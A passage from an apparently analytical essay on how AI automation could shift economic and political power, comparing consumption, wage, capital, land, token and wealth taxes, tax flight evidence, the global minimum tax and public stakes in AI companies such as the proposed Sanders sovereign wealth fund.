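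Governments have leverage over these companies too. A data center is large, hard to move and dependent on electricity, so the government where it stands can tax it, cut off its power or seize it. This is much easier than controlling the skills of millions of workers. A few companies and the governments that host their machines could therefore settle important decisions by bargaining with each other. Citizens would take part only through their government, so their votes would matter more as their other sources of power weakened. People in countries without much compute would have little influence even if their own democracy worked perfectly.

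### What the law can protect in advance

No law can make a strike costly to an employer who doesn't need the strikers, or make a government depend on people who earn nothing. But laws can protect some other forms of power, and people have the most leverage to demand those laws while their work is still valuable.

- *The vote.* This is the firmest protection, especially in old democracies with independent courts. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, which is too optimistic. France gave all men the vote after the 1848 revolution, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.
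- *Ownership.* Property rights usually protect shares better than yearly benefits, which a new government can cut. Trammell and Patel think only spreading capital itself keeps real power widely distributed. The shares would need voting rights that matter, however. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, all its ordinary shares together, including the public's, have carried only 49.9 percent of the general vote.
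- *Government revenue.* The oil evidence suggests a safeguard against governments that no longer need taxpayers. A law could send income from publicly owned AI companies directly to citizens, so that the government had to tax some of it back and justify its spending. A legislature could repeal an ordinary law of this kind, so it would be much safer in a constitution.
- *Human control of force.* A law could require people to command the police and army and to approve the use of weapons, which would preserve their ability to refuse orders. The other protections depend on this one, because a ruler with an obedient automated army could ignore them all. It is also hard to maintain, since governments will want to automate if their rivals do, and outsiders can't easily check.
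- *Jobs.* Contract clauses are the weakest protection because they expire. The actors' four-year deal will be up for renegotiation in 2030, when studios may need actors less than they do now.

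## Which taxes still work when wages shrink

Rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from work. In the European Union, taxes on labor made up 51.5 percent of tax revenue in 2024, taxes on consumption 26.8 percent, and taxes on capital 21.6 percent, according to the European Commission's *Tax revenue rebounds* (2026). The 38 mostly rich countries in the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) got an average of 25.5 percent of their tax revenue from social security contributions in 2023, 23.7 percent from personal income tax, 20.5 percent from value-added tax, 11.9 percent from corporate income tax, and 5.1 percent from property taxes. In the United States, personal income and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of federal revenue in 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

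Personal income tax also falls on dividends, pensions and small businesses, but employees' pay was its largest source in all 29 countries the OECD (2025) examined, and supplied 60 to 80 percent of it in 15 of them. The OECD also reports that the share from pay has fallen since 2011 in most of these countries. Even so, governments have been taxing wages more heavily. Taxes took 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage in 2025, the most since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

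A rough calculation suggests that if labor's share of income fell from 60 to 20 percent, EU tax revenue would fall from 39.4 to about 34 percent of GDP. The European Commission (2026) puts all EU taxes at 39.4 percent of GDP in 2024, so labor taxes came to about 20 percent of GDP and capital taxes to 8.5 percent. If each tax still collected the same fraction of the income or spending it falls on, labor taxes would bring in 7 percent of GDP and capital taxes 17 percent. The loss would be serious but not a collapse, provided governments could still tax capital at today's rates when they needed twice as much revenue from it.

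### How much a tax on wages can raise

Governments could try to make up the lost revenue by raising tax rates on wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) calculates the most revenue such a tax could raise. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labor, with capital receiving a share α of income and labor 1 − α.

A tax at rate τ collects τ × (1 − α) of output. But people work less when they keep less of their pay, so hours are proportional to (1 − τ)^ε, where ε measures how strongly they respond. With ε at 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5 percent. Fewer hours also reduce output, but only in proportion to labor's importance, so

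revenue is proportional to τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

This is highest when τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labor's share gives the ceiling:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

The table uses ε = 0.5 and holds the amount of capital fixed.

| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue, as a share of output | Revenue, as a share of what output would be without the tax |
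|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 75% | 49% | 31% |
| 60% | 83% | 33% | 23% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% | 14% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% | 4% |

The last column is lower because the tax shrinks the economy. If capital receives 80 percent of income, even a 91 percent tax on wages would raise only about the same share of GDP as all taxes raise in Mexico, the least-taxed OECD country.

The ceiling applies to revenue as a share of output, and output may grow a great deal. If the economy became four times as large while capital's share rose to 80 percent, maximum revenue would rise from 49 to 73 percent of the old output. That might let a government keep buying what it buys today for a while, but wage taxes could not fund pensions or transfers that keep up with average income.

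### Why a consumption tax comes first

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax once labor's share has fallen. They show that a consumption tax at a constant rate *t* has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at the rate *t*/(1 + *t*). A 25 percent consumption tax, for example, reduces what wages and existing savings can buy by a fifth. If wages shrink, the tax still raises revenue from existing wealth.

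A consumption tax does not reduce the reward for saving. At 5 percent interest, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. With a 25 percent consumption tax, the saver can buy $80 worth of goods now or $346 worth later, which is still 4.3 times as much. A 30 percent tax on the interest would cut the return to 3.5 percent, and the $100 would grow to only $281. The saver could then buy only 2.8 times as much by waiting, so some people would save less and the economy would have fewer machines.

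If nobody earned wages, a consumption tax could not discourage work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of this economy, a government could set an extremely high consumption tax and share the revenue equally, which would nearly equalize consumption without reducing investment. At a rate of 400 percent, a $1 loaf costs $5, so wealth buys 80 percent less.

Real taxes would run into trouble long before that, because people would buy on the black market or do more for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of a dishwasher. A high tax on it makes washing by hand more attractive, because the time spent washing isn't taxed. The damage from such distortions grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a 40 percent tax does about four times as much harm as a 20 percent tax. A government could reduce the damage by charging higher rates on goods that people use in time-consuming activities,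 though most economists think this isn't worth the trouble today.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace every tax in the United States. Taxes raise about a quarter of GDP, and consumption is about two thirds of it. If the owners of capital reinvested so much that consumption fell to 40 percent of GDP, the rate would have to be 62.5 percent. The United States has no value-added tax, so it would also have to build most of the system for collecting a consumption tax.

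The bigger weakness is that owners pay a consumption tax only when they spend. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, people value wealth only for what it buys. But wealth also brings votes in companies and influence over governments, and a family that keeps reinvesting would keep both. A consumption tax could therefore make living standards much more equal while leaving the same few people in control of the economy.

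### The argument over taxing capital

Korinek and Lockwood's preference for taxing consumption follows a long tradition in economics. Atkinson and Stiglitz argued in 1976 that the best tax on capital is zero. A tax on savings is in effect an extra tax on later purchases, so it discourages both work and saving. A progressive tax on earnings can achieve the same redistribution while discouraging only work. This argument is persuasive when inequality comes from differences in earnings, but it offers little guidance when some people own the machines and nobody earns much.

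Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, compares this result with one from Stanley Fischer in 1980. Fischer's result implies that once everyone has finished saving, a government should impose a 100 percent tax, because the tax can't change past decisions. Real governments must consider future savers as well as existing wealth. In theory, they could take a large part of existing wealth once and promise never to do it again. Japan did impose a one-time levy in 1946 and 1947, with a top rate of 90 percent. Elsewhere, savers would have little reason to believe the promise. Hemel adds that very low taxes on capital may also worry savers, because growing inequality makes a later seizure more likely.

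A second pair of zero-tax results came from Judd in 1985 and Chamley in 1986, who both concluded that a tax on capital should eventually fall to zero. In Judd's model, the government taxes capital owners to help workers who don't save. In Chamley's, everyone is alike and the government taxes capital to pay for its spending.

*Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) showed that this conclusion does not follow from the models. In Judd's model, the best long-run tax is positive and substantial whenever the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, which measures how readily people postpone spending when saving pays better, is below 1. When this elasticity is low, owners who expect future taxes save more, because they need larger savings to afford the same spending later. When it is above 1, the best tax falls to zero, but possibly only after centuries of high rates.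 Chamley and Judd had assumed that the economy settles into a stable long-run state, and *Positive Long Run Capital Taxation* (Iovino, 2015) explains that in some cases it doesn't. *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* (Sanchirico, 2020) traces Judd's result to an unstated assumption about how saving responds to tax.

These findings are easier to reconcile with Korinek and Lockwood's advice than they look. As Straub and Werning (2015) noted in an earlier presentation, Chamley and Judd restrict the use of consumption taxes. Korinek and Lockwood allow them, and find that a government able to tax consumption as much as it likes has no need to tax the normal return on capital. They agree that taxing it becomes worthwhile under certain conditions:

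- *The consumption tax has reached its practical limit.* The first few percent of a capital tax do very little harm to investment, but they move money from rich to poor immediately.
- *Governments can't tell normal returns from economic rent.* If one rate has to cover both, the best rate is higher, because the part that falls on rent does no harm.
- *People can't borrow freely.* A family with no savings gains nothing when the government abolishes a tax on savings, but still pays the higher consumption tax that replaces it.

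All three conditions already hold to some extent, so a modest capital tax is reasonable even now. The case for a high one depends on how owners respond.

### Who pays a tax on capital

Albrecht thinks workers would pay much of a tax on investment returns. Suppose savers refuse to invest unless they earn a certain return after tax. If the government taxes that return, they invest less until machines become scarce enough to earn the old after-tax return again. Firms pay more for machines, each worker has fewer of them, and wages fall.

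The table shows how large this effect could be. Output starts at 100, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, and machines never wear out. The government taxes all capital income at 20 percent and gives the money to workers.

| Capital share | Workers' income without the tax | When the tax begins | After investment has fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65 | 72 | 64 |
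| 80% | 20 | 36 | 15 |

In the long run, a capital tax lowers workers' wages by more than they receive from the government. The loss is worse when production depends more on capital, because a 20 percent tax then shrinks the capital stock by two thirds and output by 59 percent. Albrecht points out a tension in Trammell and Patel's case for a global capital tax. They expect capital to accumulate without limit because saving responds so strongly to returns, but that response would also make the tax fail. An agreement among all countries would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but owners could still save less.

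The table also shows that his argument doesn't settle the matter, because workers gain a great deal at first and the losses build up only as the capital stock shrinks. A simple version of Judd's model in one university course's *Lecture 3 slides* shows how the early gains can outweigh the later losses. In it, owners of capital spend a constant fraction of their wealth and in the long run require the same after-tax return whatever the tax rate. If people value next year's well-being at 96 percent of this year's, the best long-run tax is 4 percent of principal and interest together. Capital then earns 8.5 percent a year before tax and 4.2 percent after, so the tax takes about half of the income from it.

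Albrecht is right that a capital tax is a poor way to help workers over several generations if savers insist on a fixed return. Nobody knows whether they would do so in an economy where a few very rich families do most of the saving. He accepts that governments could still tax consumption or land, and neither tax raises the cost of a machine.

### Land and monopoly profits

A tax on the unimproved value of land takes rent from the owner without reducing the amount of land or what the economy can produce with it. Korinek and Lockwood list other things in roughly fixed supply that governments could tax the same way, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits, and data that nobody can collect again. They warn that the supply of some resources only appears fixed. Companies find new rare earth deposits by exploring, for example, and would explore less under a heavy tax.

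The main limit on taxing natural resources is how little money they would bring in. They earn less than 5 percent of income today, so taxing away all of that income would replace at most about an eighth of the tax revenue EU countries now raise. The estimate excludes urban land. Taxing that land too could raise more, but assessors would have to separate the value of each plot from the value of the building on it.

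Energy is easier to tax because electricity meters already measure how much each data center uses. But a tax on electricity would discourage people from building more power plants and raise household bills.

Monopoly profits are another kind of economic rent, and a *cash-flow tax* can tax them without taxing normal returns. It lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but not deduct interest. Suppose the normal return is 8 percent, the tax rate is 25 percent, and a company invests $100. The deduction saves it $25 now. If the investment pays $108 a year later, the company owes $27, which is worth $25 today, so the tax costs it nothing overall. If the investment pays $130, the company owes $32.50, which in today's money is about $5 more than it saved, or a quarter of its rent.

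A tax on excess profits works only if the government also pays companies when they lose money, which governments are reluctant to do. The government also can't easily distinguish a monopoly from a lucky gamble. If ten companies each risk $1 billion on an AI model and one succeeds, its huge profit may be no larger than was needed to persuade all ten to try.

Which taxes are enough also depends on how far automation has gone. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik model a company with a monopoly on AI. When AI begins to replace workers, the monopoly's profit is too small to compensate them, so the government also has to tax the rising pay of the people who build AI. Later, the profit alone is enough to restore the replaced workers' old standard of living. The model leaves out machines, land and savings, so it describes the early years of automation better than an economy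 that owners of capital dominate.

### Robots, compute and tokens

Proposals to tax AI directly differ mainly in whether they would tax equipment or consumption. A tax on robots or chips is a tax on capital and discourages companies from building them. A *token tax* charges for the use of AI models per unit of text or data, and its effect depends on who pays it.

Suppose a bank can have a loan application checked by AI for $90 or by a person for $95. A 10 percent token tax raises the AI's price to $99, so the bank hires the person. The check costs $5 more than it needs to, and the government collects nothing. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax only personal use of AI, just as a value-added tax falls only on consumers because businesses get the tax they pay refunded.

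A tax on robots or AI might be worth its cost if it preserves jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2025 that such taxes could push inventors toward tools that make workers more productive, which helps when redistributing money is costly. They also found that this stops working once labor has lost most of its value, because no tool can then make labor worth much.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka are more pessimistic about token taxes in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, the owners of chips and robots eventually receive nearly all the income, because AI software can spread to every machine able to run it, which makes equipment the last bottleneck. Revenue from taxing software therefore shrinks toward zero as a share of income. A 20 percent tax on software income raises 6 percent of all income if software earns 30 percent of the total, but 0.6 percent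 if software earns 3 percent.

The table sets their conclusions beside Korinek and Lockwood's. Growiec and colleagues assume that the government divides the revenue equally among everyone.

| Tax on | Korinek and Lockwood's advice while people still do most of the spending | Effect on income inequality after full automation, according to Growiec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Use as the main tax | Falls, but less than with a capital tax |
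| Land | Use, since it does no harm to production | Falls somewhat |
| Capital, including chips and robots | Use only if consumption taxes reach their limit | Falls |
| Tokens | Charge only final consumers | No lasting change |

Growiec and colleagues disagree with Korinek and Lockwood about capital partly because the two groups study different questions. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how people decide to save, so their model can't show the damage that worries Korinek and Lockwood, but it can show that a tax on equipment would fall on whatever earns most of the income.

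Their verdict on token taxes may be too harsh. They treat income from software and hardware as separate, but the price of a token has to cover both. Even if software came to earn almost nothing, a tax on the full price of tokens would still raise money, because it would fall mostly on the chips that produce them. It would then have the drawbacks of a compute tax.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Larsen and others to limit how many robots and chips can be built and to auction the permits. This would work much like a tax on equipment, with the revenue paid to citizens as a dividend. Companies would find the permits harder to avoid than a tax because they would have to buy them before building anything.

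### When almost nobody spends the income

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which most of what AI produces does not go to human consumption. AI systems might control the capital and use it for their own purposes, or a few people who already have all they want might own it and reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, and a tax on capital would become the main source of revenue. The intermediate scenario excludes control by AI systems, but it allows for the case with a few human owners.

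Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. Cutting more this year leaves less to grow. If people live on the tax revenue, and each extra 1 percent of consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are, the lifetime value of a tax rate τ is, apart from terms that τ doesn't affect,

ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

where β is the value people place on next year's well-being compared with this year's. A higher rate raises the part with ln(τ), because people receive more each year, and lowers the part with ln(1 − τ), because the capital grows more slowly. The total is highest when τ = 1 − β. Economists commonly estimate that people discount the future by about 4 percent a year, so the best tax is about 4 percent.

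The 4 percent tax applies to the whole capital stock, including the year's gains. If 100 units of capital become 120 in a year, the tax takes 4.8 units, or 24 percent of the gain, and the remaining 115.2 keep growing. The best rate is higher if people value extra consumption less as they get richer, because they then have less reason to wait for a much richer future. With an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 0.5, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the rate is about 10.6 percent. That takes 12.7 units in the first year, or 63 percent of the gain. The capital then grows about 7 percent a year instead of 15, so after roughly 14 years the 4 percent tax would raise more each year.

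The realistic range for this tax is therefore wide and depends on a preference that economists measure poorly. Governments would probably collect it through the corporate income tax, which already falls on legal entities rather than people. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return on capital. A harvest tax would have to end those deductions, because the normal return is most of the income it is meant to tax.

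## Can capital be taxed if it can move abroad

A tax on capital raises money only while the government can reach the capital or its owner. Governments mostly tax profits where companies earn or report them, so a company can lower its bill by building its next factory in a country with lower taxes. A tax on a person's worldwide wealth depends on where that person lives, so an owner might reduce it by moving abroad, but not by moving a factory.

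### The case for a progressive capital tax

Trammell and Patel want all countries to tax capital at rates that rise with wealth. They accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. But they object that it would leave large investors' higher returns in place, so ownership would keep concentrating.

Of the two hypothetical families from earlier, the Bells spend 4 percent of their wealth each year and reinvest 6 percent, while the Moores spend 5.6 percent and reinvest 1.4 percent. A 25 percent consumption tax takes a fifth of what each family spends, which is 0.8 percent of the Bells' wealth and 1.1 percent of the Moores'. Both families can reinvest as much as before, so the wealth gap keeps widening. The equal payments help the Moores catch up only if they save them. To stop the gap from widening, a government would have to take about 4.3 percent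 of the Bells' wealth every year and nothing from the Moores.

A consumption tax with higher rates for big spenders has a different weakness. If rich people expect a later government to cut the rates, they can postpone their spending and keep control of their companies in the meantime.

Trammell and Patel admit that a capital tax would do more harm after full automation than it does now. When machines can build more machines, growth depends on how much people reinvest, so a tax that reduces saving slows growth permanently. They would accept slower growth to keep ownership, and the power that comes with it, widely spread.

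### Why automation makes capital more mobile

Most equipment never moves. It wears out, and its owner decides where to put the replacement. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make relocation easier for three reasons:

- *Faster turnover.* Higher returns give owners more to reinvest each year, and rapid progress makes old equipment obsolete sooner.
- *No need for skilled workers.* A shortage of trained people limits where companies can build today. A robot factory could run in an almost empty region.
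- *Sites outside any country.* New technology may let companies run large amounts of equipment in international waters or in space.

Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She reinvests all her returns and puts every new machine in the other country. If *r* is the yearly return after depreciation and *d* is the share of its value that equipment loses each year, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital after *t* years, where

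((1 + *r*)/(1 − *d*))^*t* = 1.5

| Return after depreciation | Value equipment loses each year | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.3 years |
| 18% | None | 2.4 years |
| 100% | None | 7 months |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year |

For this example, Trammell and Patel give rounder figures of about a decade at 5 percent and a year at 100 percent. The last row uses an estimate they cite that AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year. Chips are therefore already almost as mobile as other capital would be in an economy that doubled every year.

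Tax havens would also become harder to punish. In 2010 the United States forced Switzerland to give up its bank secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on American payments to banks that hid American accounts. Such threats work because havens have small populations and therefore small economies. After full automation, a haven's economy could grow without more people. If it started with 1 percent of the world's capital and attracted all new investment, it would hold more capital than the rest of the world combined after 14 years at a 5 percent return, and after one year at 100 percent. Trammell and Patel fear that it could then ignore sanctions or threaten the countries imposing them.

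### What holds a data center in place

Access to electricity does the most to keep data centers from moving abroad for now, because new grid connections are slow to build. Companies also need building permits, and American export rules restrict which countries can receive the most advanced chips. Being near customers matters less, because a company can train a model far from the people who use it, though banks and hospitals may want their data to stay in the country.

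Chips lose value quickly. A company that already had $10 billion of chips and had to wait a year for power in another country would lose about $3 billion of their value, so it would rather pay any smaller tax than move. A government with spare power can therefore tax data centers more heavily than Trammell and Patel's argument implies. This advantage lasts only until other countries have built their own power plants and grid connections.

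### Whether rich people leave

A wealth tax usually covers residents' assets everywhere, so owners can escape it only by emigrating, hiding wealth or saving less. Sweden taxed household wealth above a threshold at 1.5 percent until 2007. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) compares households that had paid the tax with slightly less wealthy ones before and after its unexpected repeal. The repeal made wealthy people 30 percent less likely to leave. But few had been leaving, so adding one percentage point to the top rate would reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent in the long run. Reforms in Denmark had similar effects.

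When Swedish business owners subject to the tax emigrated, employment in their firms fell by 33 percent, mostly because some firms closed. Other Swedish firms absorbed 45 percent of those that closed, and their workers lost little pay. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that raising the top rate by one percentage point would reduce national employment by 0.02 percent through emigration.

One study finds that for each dollar of wealth tax, the government loses 22 cents because people leave and 54 cents because people save less, avoid the tax or evade it. If both losses come out of the same dollar, the government keeps 24 cents. A worldwide agreement to tax wealth could recover the 22 cents and whatever part of the 54 cents comes from hiding wealth abroad. The Swedish estimates of emigration may be too low for a broader tax, because Sweden exempted private businesses in which the owner held more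 than 25 percent. Many of the richest entrepreneurs therefore had less reason to leave.

Evasion matters more where banks don't report what their customers own. Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) found that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, declared wealth rose by at least 43 percent within six years. About a quarter of the increase came from people moving and a fifth from rising house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest, so people had probably been hiding much of it.

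Moving within a country is easier than emigrating. When Spain brought back its wealth tax in 2011, Madrid was the only region that charged nothing. Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano, in *Paraísos Fiscales, Wealth Taxation, and Mobility*, found that within five years the number of wealthy people in Madrid had risen by 10 percent relative to other regions. Some may have moved only on paper. Madrid's income tax revenue rose by 5 percent and other regions' revenue from the tax fell by about 2.5 percent, according to Nova SBE Public Policy Institute (2025). The published study, *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (2025), puts the loss of income tax at six times the direct loss of wealth tax. Even Madrid would collect more in total if all regions agreed on a common rate above zero.

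The strongest evidence of tax flight comes from Norway, which raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent in 2022 and its dividend tax from 31.6 to 35.2 percent. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) found that the share of households emigrating each year rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent among those with more than 100 million kroner (about $10 million) in wealth, but barely changed among those with 15 to 25 million. Firms whose owners left lost 12.6 percent of their revenue relative to firms whose owners stayed.

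In Blandhol's model, the reform eventually cuts Norway's wealth tax revenue by more than 80 percent, far more than Jakobsen and colleagues found. The model treats much of the 2022 surge in departures as permanent. If 2 percent of rich households left every year and none returned, half would be gone in about 35 years. But some of the people who left in 2022 may only have moved earlier than planned. Norway is also unusually easy to leave, because a treaty immediately frees people who move to Switzerland from Norwegian tax. The 80 percent figure is probably closer to a worst case than a forecast.

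None of these countries taxed wealth at close to the 4.3 percent that would stop the Bells from pulling ahead. The studies are good evidence that a tax of about 1 percent can work despite emigration, but weak evidence about a tax high enough to stop wealth from concentrating.

Rich people can also fight a tax before it exists. In November 2026 California voted on a one-time 5 percent tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. Opponents raised more than $333 million and outspent supporters ten to one, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Fifty-two percent of voters rejected the tax, and voters narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada before the cutoff date for owing the tax and gave more than $100 million to a group opposing it (TaxProf Blog's *Testing the Limits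 of Neoclassical Tax Mobility Arguments* (2026)). Even in Norway, where a wealth tax is long established, a 2025 poll found that 39 percent wanted to keep or raise it and 51 percent wanted to reduce or abolish it (BNN Bloomberg's *Norway’s lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025)).

### Taxing companies

Corporate tax rates affect investment. The United States cut its rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2017. In *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (2024), Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick estimate that the reform raised corporate investment by about 11 percent and will eventually raise pay by less than $1,000 a year per worker. White House economists had predicted at least $4,000.

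The tax's modest effect on pay suggests that capital is still far from fully mobile. If it were, workers would bear the whole tax because they can't easily move abroad. If wages became a small part of income, more of the burden would fall on other things that can't move, such as land.

Since companies can play countries off against each other, governments have agreed on a minimum rate of 15 percent for groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. It still owes $10 million, and the rules determine who can collect it:

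1. The country where the company earned the profit can charge the $10 million itself, through a *domestic top-up tax*.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the bill.

A haven therefore gains nothing by charging less than 15 percent, because another country would collect the difference. Ireland expects the higher rate to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) asks whether countries will now compete through looser regulation and tax incentives instead.

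The agreement has a large gap for AI. Since January 2026, groups with American headquarters have been able to avoid the second and third rules, though they still owe domestic top-up taxes (A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*). The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, and the exemption was partly meant to prevent American retaliation, according to Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026). For Google, Anthropic and other American AI companies, the global minimum now applies only where the host country chooses to charge it. The United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building data centers, has had a domestic top-up tax since 2025 (The National's *UAE issues new regulation for top-up tax on large corporations* (2026)). Saudi Arabia will introduce one in January 2027 (The National's *Saudi Arabia announces new tax to begin on January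 1, 2027* (2026)). Participating countries will review the system by 2029.

The minimum tax also exempts some profit, eventually equal to 5 percent of a company's payroll in the country plus 5 percent of the value of its buildings and equipment there. In a country with no other corporate tax, a data center with $10 billion of equipment and $2 billion of profit would owe 15 percent on about $1.5 billion. If its profit were $500 million, it would owe nothing. The exemption is meant to favor real activity in a country over profits merely booked there, but it is largest for the machine-heavy businesses that would dominate an automated economy.

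### Taxes that are harder to escape

| Tax | What people would have to move to escape it | When the government is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Profits, taxed where a company invests | The next factory or data center | Every year |
| Sales | The customers | Every year |
| Tax payable in shares | The company's legal home, before the tax begins | When it receives dividends or sells the shares |
| Exit tax | The owner, before the assets gain value | On departure or years later |
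| Inheritance tax | The owner, often long before death | Once a generation |

A country could tax a company's worldwide profit in proportion to the share of its sales made there. If a company earned $10 billion in profit and made 6 percent of its sales in Spain, Spain would tax $600 million of that profit, wherever the company's data centers were. A simpler version taxes the sales themselves. Choi and Connell propose a national sales tax on AI use (*AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, TaxProf Blog, 2026). Its rate would rise and fall with the unemployment AI causes, and it could become a subsidy. Both versions work badly if a few owners reinvest nearly everything, because most sales would then be between automated companies, which can choose where to buy.

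A company with 100 million shares could pay a 2 percent tax by issuing about 2 million new shares to the government. The company would need no cash, and nobody would have to estimate what a private company is worth. The government would then receive part of the profits wherever the company invested later. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax of this kind on AI companies. Existing companies would find the tax hard to avoid, but founders could start new companies abroad.

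Norway's exit tax is 37.8 percent of an emigrant's unrealized gains above 3 million kroner, according to *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes*. Under rules that took effect in 2025, emigrants can pay at once, in installments over 12 years, or in full after 12 years (PwC). Earlier rules let some postpone payment indefinitely. China introduced a departure charge in July 2026, along with a 20 percent tax on income from offshore trusts.

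Exit taxes seem better at keeping businesses than at preserving revenue. In Blandhol's model, a 1 percent tax on the value of a departing owner's firm turns the reform's 1.3 percent output loss into a 0.2 percent gain, but wealth tax revenue still falls by 85 percent, compared with 88 percent without the exit tax. The tax also can't apply to gains an owner makes after leaving, so ambitious founders have a reason to leave early.

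Trammell and Patel favor taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones. People care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than a yearly tax on the living would. Moving abroad to avoid the tax is also hard to time. Before Sweden abolished its inheritance tax, an estate escaped it only if the person had lived abroad for at least ten years before dying. But if people live much longer, governments will wait much longer for the money, while the fortunes keep growing.

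Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. That would limit how fast fortunes grow, though some people would try to count investments such as research as spending.

Which of these taxes a country can use depends on whether the owners of capital live there. The United States is well placed because many of the largest AI fortunes belong to its citizens, and it taxes citizens wherever they live. Taxing capital is harder for a country that buys its AI from abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) finds that ownership of such a country's capital gradually passes to foreigners, whom a wealth tax on residents can't reach. Sales taxes and domestic top-up taxes would still reach some of the profits, but only from what foreign companies sell or earn in the country.

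## Public ownership of AI companies and computing power

A government that owns shares in an AI company earns income from them wherever the company builds its data centers, so public ownership avoids some of the difficulty of taxing capital that can move. Shares usually provide both income and votes, but a company can separate the two, as Anthropic's share structure does. Public ownership must include the income to make up for lost wages, and the votes to restrain AI companies.

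### Why the date of purchase matters

A share's price already includes what investors expect the company to earn. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that AI takes over most work, and a certain stake in AI companies would be worth $400 if it does and $25 if it doesn't. The stake then sells for about $100. Buying it now works like insurance against lost wages, because the government ends up with $400 if its citizens lose their wages and loses $75 if they keep them. If the government waits until the takeover is obvious, the same stake costs $400, so $100 buys only a quarter as much.

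A 5 percent stake in Anthropic would have cost about $9 billion fourteen months before its listing and $75 billion at the offer price. The American government did buy early into the chip maker Intel, taking a 10 percent stake in 2025 in place of a grant. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). That investment was lucky, though, and is weak evidence that others would do as well.

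Buying early also means risking borrowed money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that economists on the left and right have warned about this because the United States runs a deficit. If the government borrowed $100 for the stake in the example and AI disappointed, taxpayers would owe $100 and own shares worth $25, though they would still earn wages. A tax that companies pay in shares avoids the loan by putting the cost on existing shareholders.

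### The Sanders bill

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would create a state-owned investment fund and fill it with a one-time tax of 50 percent of the stock of AI companies. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robots. They would pay in new shares, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury, as the think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?* Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI business first.

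The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. The $7 trillion is harder to confirm. Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $7.7 trillion, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, and half of that is about $3.9 trillion. The estimate must therefore include chip makers and cloud companies, and it assumes that share prices would not fall when the government took half.

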